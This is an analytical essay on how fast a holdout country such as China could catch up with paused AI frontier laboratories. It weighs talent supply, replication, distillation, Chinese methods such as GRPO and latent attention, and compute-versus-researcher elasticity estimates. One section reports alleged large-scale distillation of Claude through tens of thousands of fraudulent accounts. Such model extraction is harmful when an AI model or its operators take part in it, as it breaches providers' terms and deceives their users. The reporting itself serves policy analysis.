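Laboratories may ask for so little experience because talented young people become useful quickly, or because they can't find enough experienced people. Both are probably true. Liang says that DeepSeek hires for ability rather than experience, and its results support him. But Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay 10 million yuan a year for people with three to five years of the right experience if new graduates could do the same work. A student who joined a laboratory in 2026 would have that much experience between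 2029 and 2031, too late to help a holdout that expected to catch up within a year or two.

Replacements for lost leaders would come sooner from the few thousand people already on the teams. They need a chance to lead a large training run, and the number of chances depends on compute. If a dozen companies each started two large runs a year, and each run gave three people their first experience as leaders, China would gain 72 new leaders a year, or about a third of the present 200. If a national project used the same chips for four enormous runs, it would produce only 12 new leaders unless it deliberately gave more people responsibility.

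The experience needed at the frontier also changes as models grow. In 2024 Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, gained experience training models on more than 4,000 chips, when few people in China had used even 1,000. Investors competed to fund him after he left to start his own company. By 2026 companies wanted people who had used 10,000. During a pause, the experience needed to match the halted frontier would stop changing, which would give Chinese researchers time to acquire it. A holdout that went further would need larger training runs than anyone had managed, so it could not hire people who already knew how to do them.

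## How much has China's progress depended on others being ahead?

Chinese laboratories took several of the main ideas behind their best models, and probably some of their training data, from American laboratories. They have also made real advances of their own, mostly ways to do the same work with less compute. Nobody has measured how much the borrowing and the original work each contributed, so it is hard to say how fast Chinese laboratories would progress if nobody were ahead of them.

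Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the most careful attempt to answer this question. It starts from the compute gap. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A laboratory that far behind can invent better methods and data than its rivals, replicate methods its rivals have found, or train on the outputs of their models. Only invention could take it past the leaders. If a new method benefits both sides equally, the gap stays tenfold, so each route narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

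### Replication

In late 2020 Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but gave only a rough description of its design. Within seven months a small team of academics had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. It scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about half as much compute. The team had to work out the exact architecture and training methods for itself, because DeepMind didn't publish those details until the day the team's own paper came out.

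Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, spread even faster. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. Several laboratories had their own versions within months, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 well before announcing it, so its lead was longer than these dates suggest.

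In both cases the followers could put their whole effort into one approach they knew would work. But Epoch AI doubts that replication could make up for a tenfold gap. Even a laboratory that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would continue to make progress during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could learn everything they needed by copying. The leaders also copy, especially from Chinese laboratories that publish their models and methods.

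Epoch AI also cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technologies increase their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor stand-in for research speed, as Epoch AI admits, but an effect of that size seems unlikely to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

### Distillation

Distillation gives a follower more of an advantage, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek tested distillation by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI finds that distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and orders of magnitude less on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

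The difference between the two tests is a reason not to rely on either. Evidence from wider sets of tests is thin. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one step in its training. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than the full-size versions, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Based on this evidence, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar capability several times over, though probably not tenfold.

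Distilled models also tend to fall short of their teachers. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, while the Qwen models distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. None of the four distilled Qwen models that Epoch AI lists matched R1 on any of its three tests. A developer can then improve a distilled model with reinforcement learning, but that takes practice tasks and compute, as it did for the original developer.

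Epoch AI concludes that invention, replication and distillation together probably don't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. It accepts that there could be another breakthrough as large as reasoning models, but points out that those came from OpenAI, which has plenty of compute.

### The accusations of 2026

American companies and officials say that Chinese laboratories have distilled their models on a huge scale, without permission. The complaints go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, published the first detailed figures in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three laboratories of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through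 about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven laboratories.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
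| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | – | No count; allegedly bought transcripts from resellers |

These totals depend heavily on which accounts Anthropic traces to which company. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory was responsible for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). To reach 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba would have had to run close to its alleged peak of 3 million a day for weeks. It is more likely that Anthropic had linked more accounts to Alibaba by September.

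Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. If so, some of the people impressed by Kimi or DeepSeek were really using Claude. Such rerouting would not affect tests that outsiders ran on downloaded copies of the Chinese models.

The US government has gone further than the companies. A White House memo in April accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, 2026, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity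 agency accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the "core" of their development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

Most of the companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not answer questions from the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). In the same article, Tian Feng, formerly of a SenseTime research institute, said that the whole industry uses distillation and that the charges were meant to hold China back. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the allegations (TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*), and China's commerce ministry later said they had no basis in fact or law (Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*,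 2026).

Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, responded to the claims about K3 by saying that the model's gains came from an original architecture, not from copying existing models (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Randy Xian, another Moonshot employee, pointed out that K3 came out about two weeks after the public release of Fable 5, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

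Xian's reply is convincing about pretraining, which takes months, but less so about the last stage of training, which can use a few billion tokens and finish quickly. Anthropic says that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But Anthropic's September figures don't support Kratsios's claim either, because they link Moonshot mainly to Claude Opus, which is less capable than Fable. The only distillation case involving Fable seems to have been an attempt that Zhipu abandoned. So there is little public evidence that Moonshot distilled Fable 5, though there is rather more that it trained on Claude.

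Huang's denial is compatible with that, because a model with an original architecture can still be trained on Claude's answers. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised the release of K3, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance, according to 李. His view carries some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and has complained about distillation.

None of this shows how much distillation helped. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese laboratories' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September it wrote that its own experiments had produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected, but it did not publish the size of those gains. Anthropic also sells a competing product, campaigns for tighter chip controls, and relies on account records that outsiders can't inspect. EconoTimes' *U.S.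 Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the official disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector either.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much distillation saved. The 151 million exchanges Alibaba allegedly made are nearly 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, but they can't have been 190 times as useful, because later examples mostly repeat what a model has learned from earlier ones. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving, which predates most of the accusations, remains the closest thing to an independent estimate.

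### What Chinese laboratories have invented

DeepSeek's two best-known inventions, both from 2024, save compute in different places. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs while it is running. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each new token it looks back over all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token in every layer. The keys help it find relevant tokens, and the values hold the information it takes from them. With long texts and many users, this store fills the chip's memory.

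DeepSeek's model saves memory by storing one much shorter set of numbers for each token and computing the keys and values from it. During training, the model learns which information to preserve in that shorter set. The same chip can then handle longer texts or more users. Google had already saved memory by making parts of a model share keys and values, so DeepSeek was improving on earlier work.

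Its other invention, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), reduces the computing resources that reinforcement learning needs. In the usual method, which OpenAI published in 2017, the developer trains a second model to predict how well each attempt at a task will score. The main model learns from the difference between the predicted and actual scores. The second model can be as large as the main one, so it takes a lot of memory and compute.

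GRPO does without it. The main model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt with the group's average. If attempt *i* scores *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose the model tries a maths problem eight times, gets it right twice, and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, the problem adds nothing to training, so the developer needs tasks that the model gets right only some of the time.

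DeepSeek published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it later used to train R1, seven months before OpenAI released o1. It therefore already had a suitable training method when OpenAI showed how much reasoning ability reinforcement learning could produce. Before then, it may have lacked a reason to spend so much of its scarce compute on that approach.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is better evidence of originality than R1, since it was not a response to one particular American breakthrough. In July 2026 it topped a web-page coding leaderboard run by the testing company Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said it challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones, according to The Information. K3 still trailed the top few closed models on most other tests (*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI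 model works*).

Moonshot says changes to the architecture made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. One change revises the residual connections that Kaiming He and his colleagues introduced. In a standard model, each layer adds its result to a running total and passes the total on. In K3, a layer can draw selectively on blocks of earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this change matched a standard one while using 20% less training compute.

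A 2.5-fold gain is large, but it would not close a tenfold gap while American laboratories were also improving. If they had stopped, three such gains would be more than enough to close it.

### Better researchers or more experiments?

The advances that changed the field most came from American companies with plenty of compute. Epoch AI's examples are language models based on the Transformer (the architecture Google published in 2017), reasoning models, and scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with size, data and compute. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot made language models cheaper to train and run.

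This record could mean that American companies had better researchers, or that their researchers could run more experiments. The two explanations are hard to separate because the same companies had both advantages. A company that can pay for enormous amounts of compute can usually also outbid its rivals for researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about double after adjusting for the cost of living.

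Some evidence suggests that compute was the leading laboratories' main advantage. Most of the compute that AI laboratories buy goes on experiments, and some methods give larger savings in larger models, so a laboratory that can run only small tests may reject an idea that would have worked at a larger scale. OpenAI had to train many models of different sizes to find scaling laws. Kaiming He's team invented residual connections in Beijing, using an American company's resources. This is only one case, but it is evidence that China had capable researchers.

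The Transformer is evidence for the opposite view. Google's researchers needed only eight chips and three and a half days to train the larger model in their original paper. Many university groups could have afforded that, so Google's advantage was probably its people and their freedom to explore. Epoch AI concedes that some famous advances may not have needed much compute, but thinks it significant that they still came from companies with a lot of it.

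The fact that the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from outside China may be less significant than it looks, because China had few elite researchers when the early advances were made. It employed about 11% of the world's elite researchers in 2019, and probably around a third by the time o1 appeared in 2024. If each breakthrough had been equally likely to come from any elite researcher in the world, the chance that none came from China would still have been better than even. Three breakthroughs are too few to show that Chinese researchers were worse or that they were short of compute.

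Each laboratory's choice of what to work on is also misleading, because it depends partly on how much compute the laboratory has. A company short of chips has good reason to look for savings, and DeepSeek found some, but nobody knows what its researchers would have tried with ten times the compute. Epoch AI suggests that scarcity may encourage bolder ideas, since a failed training run costs less when the run is smaller, though some Chinese AI leaders complain of too little risk-taking.

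### After the leaders stop

Epoch AI's conclusion is about a race in which both sides keep advancing, so it doesn't carry over directly to a pause. During a pause, the holdout would not fall further behind while it spent three months training a copy of a rival's model, and the paused companies could not use Chinese advances to train stronger models of their own. Methods that can't make up for a tenfold gap while the leader keeps advancing could, given time, do so once the leader has stopped.

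Replication would still take few resources until the holdout caught up, because existing papers and staff knowledge would remain usable. Distillation would also continue as long as the paused companies kept selling access to their models. Under the AI Futures Project's temporary pause, all compute would serve customers, so the holdout could buy or steal more access than before.

But outsiders can distil only the models they can use. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the general public. If the strongest models stayed private during a pause, the holdout would have to close the last part of the gap to the paused frontier without a stronger model to distil.

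Distillation would mostly stop helping once the holdout reached the frontier, as a simple calculation shows. In the earlier example, a frontier model needs 100 units of compute, the requirement halves every year, and the next generation needs five times as much. Suppose the holdout has 10 units instead of 20, and distillation cuts the compute needed to match an existing model to a third but can't help with the next generation, because there would be no existing model to distill from.

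| | With distillation | Without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the paused frontier | After 21 months | After 40 months |
| Trains the next generation | After 68 months | After 68 months |
| Time between the two | 47 months | 28 months |

In this example, distillation lets the holdout catch up 19 months sooner but doesn't change when it moves ahead, so preventing distillation would only delay the catching up. In practice, distillation would probably also help a little beyond the frontier, because the holdout could build on the model it had distilled, and a weaker model can still help make a stronger one. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and Alibaba used it to help build training tasks and software.

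The calculation also assumes that methods would improve just as fast if the holdout were working alone, which is doubtful. Epoch AI guesses that Chinese models have stayed a fairly steady distance behind because the gap in compute has not changed much. A steady compute gap would explain this only if Chinese methods had also improved about as fast as American ones, and some of that improvement came from the Americans. If half of it did, then with nobody left to copy, the compute requirement would halve every two years instead of every year, and the 47 months between catching up and training the next generation would become 94. More chips or faster invention would shorten that, but more distillation would not.

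## How far can more researchers make up for less compute?

More researchers can partly make up for a shortage of compute, but nobody knows how much. In 2025, the first attempt to measure this from AI companies' own choices gave two contradictory answers. One implies that a holdout with a ninth of the leader's compute and twice its researchers could work almost as fast as the leader did before the pause, while the other implies that the extra researchers would hardly help.

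### The formula

Economists describe trade-offs between inputs with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amount of each input. Here the inputs are researchers and the compute they use, and the output is research speed, or how fast a laboratory improves its methods. The formula also needs a weight, for how much research relies on compute rather than people, and an elasticity of substitution, for how easily one input replaces the other. When the elasticity is near 0, adding more of one input does little without more of the other. When it is well above 1, a laboratory can replace most of one input with the other.

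Let *K* be research compute, *L* the number of researchers, *a* the weight on compute and *σ* the elasticity of substitution. Research speed *F* is then

*F* = [*aK*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ]¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

If *σ* is 1, *r* is 0 and the formula becomes *F* = *K*ᵃ*L*¹⁻ᵃ. A 10% increase in an input then has the same percentage effect on *F* however scarce that input is.

If *σ* is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with equal weights on researchers and compute and an *r* of −0.2, which corresponds to a *σ* of about 0.83. In that case, adding researchers could make research at most 32 times as fast. If *σ* is 0.5, the limit is twice as fast. If *σ* is above 1, there is no limit.

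### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research would run short of compute. But they assumed that AI contributed nothing to research in those years, so their data describe human researchers.

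Whitfill and Wu infer the elasticity from how companies respond to prices. A company that wants to do research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher when pay rises relative to the price of compute, and the elasticity measures how much more. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies use 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Whitfill and Wu took pay figures from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where they could, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They took staff numbers from PitchBook, a company database, and compute prices from the rates cloud providers charge for chips.

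The first estimate, which measured compute in raw operations, put the elasticity of substitution between compute and research staff at 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and companies had bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect if compute easily replaces people.

But someone with an idea for a large model may have to test it on a model of similar size, and frontier models have grown much faster than computing has become cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore also divided each company's research compute by the compute it used for training, to get the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and an elasticity of 0 would mean that researchers and experiments can't replace each other at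 all.

The same spending can support both answers, depending on whether compute is counted in operations or experiments. Suppose pay stays the same and the price of an operation halves, but frontier models come to need ten times as many operations. A full-size experiment then costs five times as much. Suppose companies also spend a growing share of their budgets on compute. If compute is counted in operations, they are buying more of it as it gets cheaper, which suggests that it is a good replacement for staff. But an experiment has become more expensive, so if compute is counted in experiments, the growing share suggests that companies can't do without it.

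Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each version. The data behind the first are better. But if the first version were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely.

Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and just two of them are for DeepSeek, the only Chinese company. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for OpenAI in the same year in which final training runs took only 10% of research and development compute and experiments took the other 90%. The two figures may measure different things, but their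 ratios of research compute to training compute differ by a factor of 27.

A constant error in that ratio would not affect the estimated elasticity, which depends on changes over time. The bigger problem is the assumption that the ratio never changed. If research compute is always a third of training compute, each company can always run the same number of near-frontier experiments. The second calculation then measures only whether companies employed fewer people for a given size of training run when staff became relatively expensive. This is very weak evidence about whether people can replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

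The first estimate fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. A value below 1 would limit how far more researchers can make up for less compute, though Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as similar throughout. The second estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive in September 2026. They would like a company to randomly vary how much staff and compute its research teams get, then compare the teams' progress, though they admit this would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

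### One ninth of the compute

The formula can still show how much depends on the answer. In this example, the leader's compute, number of researchers and research speed before the pause all equal 1. The holdout has a ninth of that compute, which is Parrack's ratio for China and the United States, and compute and researchers are weighted equally.

If the holdout has twice as many researchers and the elasticity is 0.5, *r* is −1 and the holdout's speed is

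*F* = 1 / (½ × 9 + ½ × ½) = 1 / 4.75 ≈ 0.21.

If the leader stops completely, a holdout six months behind would catch up in about 29 months (6 / 0.21). The table gives the holdout's speed in other cases, with the months needed to catch up in brackets.

| Holdout's researchers | Elasticity 2.58 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the leader | 0.47 (13) | 0.33 (18) | 0.20 (30) |
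| Twice as many | 0.83 (7) | 0.47 (13) | 0.21 (29) |
| Four times as many | 1.53 (4) | 0.67 (9) | 0.22 (28) |

At an elasticity of 2.58, a holdout with four times the researchers would be faster than the leader had been. At 0.5, quadrupling its researchers would only cut the time it needs to catch up from 30 months to 28. At exactly 0, which is close to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, a holdout that needed experiments as large as the leader's would move at 0.11 times the leader's speed and take 54 months to catch up, however many researchers it had.

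China is probably near the top row. It has about 1.2 elite researchers for every American one by the NeurIPS count, and the ratio is near four only in the broadest count of active researchers.

The same formula shows which input is the binding constraint. Take a holdout with as many researchers as the leader.

| | Elasticity 2.58 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in speed from 10% more compute | 2% | 5% | 9% |
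| Gain in speed from 10% more researchers | 8% | 5% | 1% |

A country with very little compute may still gain more from adding researchers than from adding chips. This is the case if researchers can easily replace chips, because the country is then already doing most of its research with people. If they can't, nearly all the benefit comes from more chips.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They rely on simplifications, including that the holdout's compute stays fixed, when it would in fact grow during a pause. If it doubled every year, the catch-up times with twice the researchers would be about 7, 11 and 17 months instead of 7, 13 and 29. Compute growth helps most when the elasticity is low, because compute is then the holdout's main constraint.

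However, the formula covers only improvements in methods. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) attributes about half of recent AI progress to larger training runs. A holdout that couldn't enlarge its training runs would miss that half, so the 13 months would become about 25.

Whitfill and Wu's full model also raises *F* to a power of at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. This reduces the leader's advantage. With a power of 0.7, a relative speed of 0.47 becomes 0.59.

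The example also leaves out what the holdout could copy, so the holdout would probably catch up sooner than the table suggests. The table's speeds are a better guide to its progress past the paused frontier.

The elasticity also matters for the participants in a slowdown. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving AI companies' compute away from research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on such research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by about a year. Their plan would leave the companies' researchers in place, so the cap would slow the participants less if the elasticity were high and those researchers could easily manage with fewer chips. A high elasticity would also mean that the shortage of chips slowed the holdout less.

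### A thousand times the talent

The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese talent can't make up for American compute. Its forecasters modelled a future in which AI systems, each as good as the best human researcher, multiply the pool of talent by 1,000, and found that research would go only 25 times as fast. They wrote that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" on that scale.

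Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the figure of 25 in steps. They first imagined that everyone at a leading company worked 30 times as fast, which would leave each hour of work with a thirtieth of the usual compute. They judged that frontier researchers would progress at 40% of their normal speed with a tenth of their compute, and at 22% with a thirtieth. Thirty times as much work at 22% of the normal speed would make overall progress about 7 times as fast.

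They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, and by roughly a half because copies of one AI system would share blind spots. The result was 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139, which they rounded to 25.

Little of this rests on measurement. Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 40% by lowering the median answer of 60% from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose work probably needs less compute than frontier research. A second method, which started from interviews with five current or former employees of frontier companies, gave 24. It is only partly independent of the first, because both use the same factor of 2.5 for better workers. A third method, which multiplied all the ways such a workforce might speed up research, gave 417, and they set it aside because it felt too high.

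Even if 1,000 times the talent would make research 25 times faster, that doesn't support the conclusion about China. A 1,000-fold increase is about ten doublings, so if the speed-up is spread evenly across them, doubling the talent would make research 38% faster, and quadrupling it would make research about 90% faster. In the formula with equal weights, a 25-fold speed-up from 1,000 times the talent corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.96, which is near the middle column of the first table, where extra researchers help a good deal.

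The 38% is probably too high for a country that only has more researchers, because the hypothetical workforce was also faster and better. For numbers alone, Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed a threefold speedup from 30 times as many workers, or about 25% per doubling. At that rate, having four times as many researchers would speed up research by about 57%, which is still substantial.

The 40% figure also makes the compute shortage look less severe. If a laboratory with a tenth of the compute keeps 40% of its speed, then one with a fifth, the AI Futures Project's ratio of China's compute to America's, keeps about 53%. Four times the researchers would raise that speed by 57%, to 83%. With a ninth of the compute and the same increase in researchers, it would reach about 65%. So the AI Futures Project is probably right that talent could not fully make up for America's advantage in compute, but by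 its own figures talent could make up for much of it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the earlier forecast in December 2025. In the new model, extra coding labour helps less and less as experiment compute runs short, and research taste becomes the main source of further gains.

Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their company would go if everyone were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with a factor of about 3.25 attributed to choosing better experiments. The sample was small and the respondents were friends of the forecasters, but if their answers are even roughly right, raising the quality of researchers would speed up progress far more than doubling their number. That would favour the United States, since China has been weaker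 in the top tier of researchers than in the overall NeurIPS count.

### How much weight should compute have?

The AI Futures Project also notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, and takes this as a sign that OpenAI finds compute more important. Cunningham and colleagues explain the economics behind this kind of argument. A company that spends its money well will keep moving it between inputs until the last dollar spent on each is equally useful. At that point, each input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of it. A 6-to-1 split would give compute a weight of about 0.86, compared with 0.5 in the worked example.

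But OpenAI's compute bill covers more than research, so 0.86 is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the rest, its weight is about 0.67.

The weight given to compute matters as much as the elasticity. Suppose the elasticity is 1 and a holdout has a ninth of the compute and twice the researchers. With a weight of 0.5, its speed is 0.47 and it catches up in 13 months. With a weight of 0.67, its speed is 0.29 and it takes 21 months, and with a weight of 0.86, its speed is 0.17 and it takes 36 months. Assuming equal weights is therefore generous to China.

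Older evidence also suggests that AI research depends on equipment more than most research does. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) studied 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. It estimated that a company doing this kind of research in a competitive market would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering, where equipment accounts for 3% to 20% of spending. Those models were tiny by today's standards, so the estimate is a poor guide to exactly how much AI research depends on equipment in 2026.

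*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute as the only limit on algorithmic progress, partly to keep the model simple. Under that assumption, extra researchers would not speed up progress, which is hard to reconcile with the salaries companies pay them.

Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the speed, which falls between these views. The formula gives 1.87, the square root of 3.5, for two laboratories with equal staff, equal weights and an elasticity of 1. Parrack's conversion is therefore equivalent to the assumptions in the middle column and adds no separate evidence for them. Parrack puts the figure below 3.5 on the grounds that running twice as many experiments at once does not produce twice the progress.

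The elasticity matters much less, though, if the leader has 3.5 times the holdout's compute rather than 9 times. With equal staff and equal weights on staff and compute, a leader with 3.5 times the compute would be 1.7 times as fast as the holdout at an elasticity of 2.58 and 2.3 times as fast at 0.5. The holdout would then need 10 to 14 months to close a six-month lag while the leader was paused. At a ratio of 9, it would need 13 to 30 months. The 3.5 is Parrack's ratio between single laboratories, and the 9 is a ratio between whole countries. The holdout's ability to put enough chips into one laboratory may therefore matter more than how well its researchers could do without them.

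### Can a holdout find better methods with few chips?

Better methods have reduced the need for compute very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They cite an estimate that better pretraining alone cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year. For all stages of training together, the estimates they cite are factors of 3.5 and 10 a year.

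If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, two years of progress would make up for a ninefold shortage of compute. At a factor of 10, it would take less than a year. But laboratories with far more compute than the holdout produced much of the past progress. How fast the holdout could improve its methods depends on how much compute it takes to find better ones.

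*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the strongest open models of their time, and estimates how much compute each method's developers used. About half of the methods could have been developed with only eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard for AI in 2023 and 2024. About half could also have been developed with no more total operations than it took to train GPT-2.

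Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no operations to develop, because they do the same calculation faster. The result is mathematically identical, so nobody has to train a model to check that they work. Some of these methods still need many chips for a short time. Developing ZeRO, which spreads the training of one model across many processors, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Barnett concluded that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably have enough hardware already. His data cover only published successes, and failed attempts may have used far more compute. Counting those attempts may not change his conclusion much. If only one idea in 20 worked, and each took eight H100s to test, a laboratory could test all 20 at once with 160 H100s.

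Other gaps in the data are more serious. Barnett counted the compute used in the paper that introduced each method, but researchers often have to test a method later on much larger models to show that it works. He also weighted all 36 methods equally, so the half that needed few chips may account for much more or much less than half of the progress. And he could include only methods that Meta and DeepSeek used in models they described publicly, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep many of theirs secret.

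Among methods that needed significant compute, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend continues to 2028, the typical new method will take hardware equal to around 1,000 H100s. A laboratory with the equivalent of 100,000 could still work on 100 such projects at a time, but it would have to choose them much more carefully than when eight chips were enough. Part of the increase may have come from researchers using more compute because they had it, rather than because they needed it. Barnett expects people with less compute would run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that suit small budgets.

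Small tests are a good substitute for large ones only if they predict what happens in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes don't. Better pretraining methods seem to have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. At the faster rate, better methods would make up for a ninefold shortage of compute in about two and a half years, and at the slower rate in almost five and a half. A laboratory limited to small models would gain less from each discovery.

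*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. It accepts that experiments that use little compute may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. But researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and they might find better ways to do so. Better methods would let a given stock of chips provide more useful experiments, which would make a large team of researchers more valuable. Finding these methods also takes good researchers, and much of the work can be done on small models.

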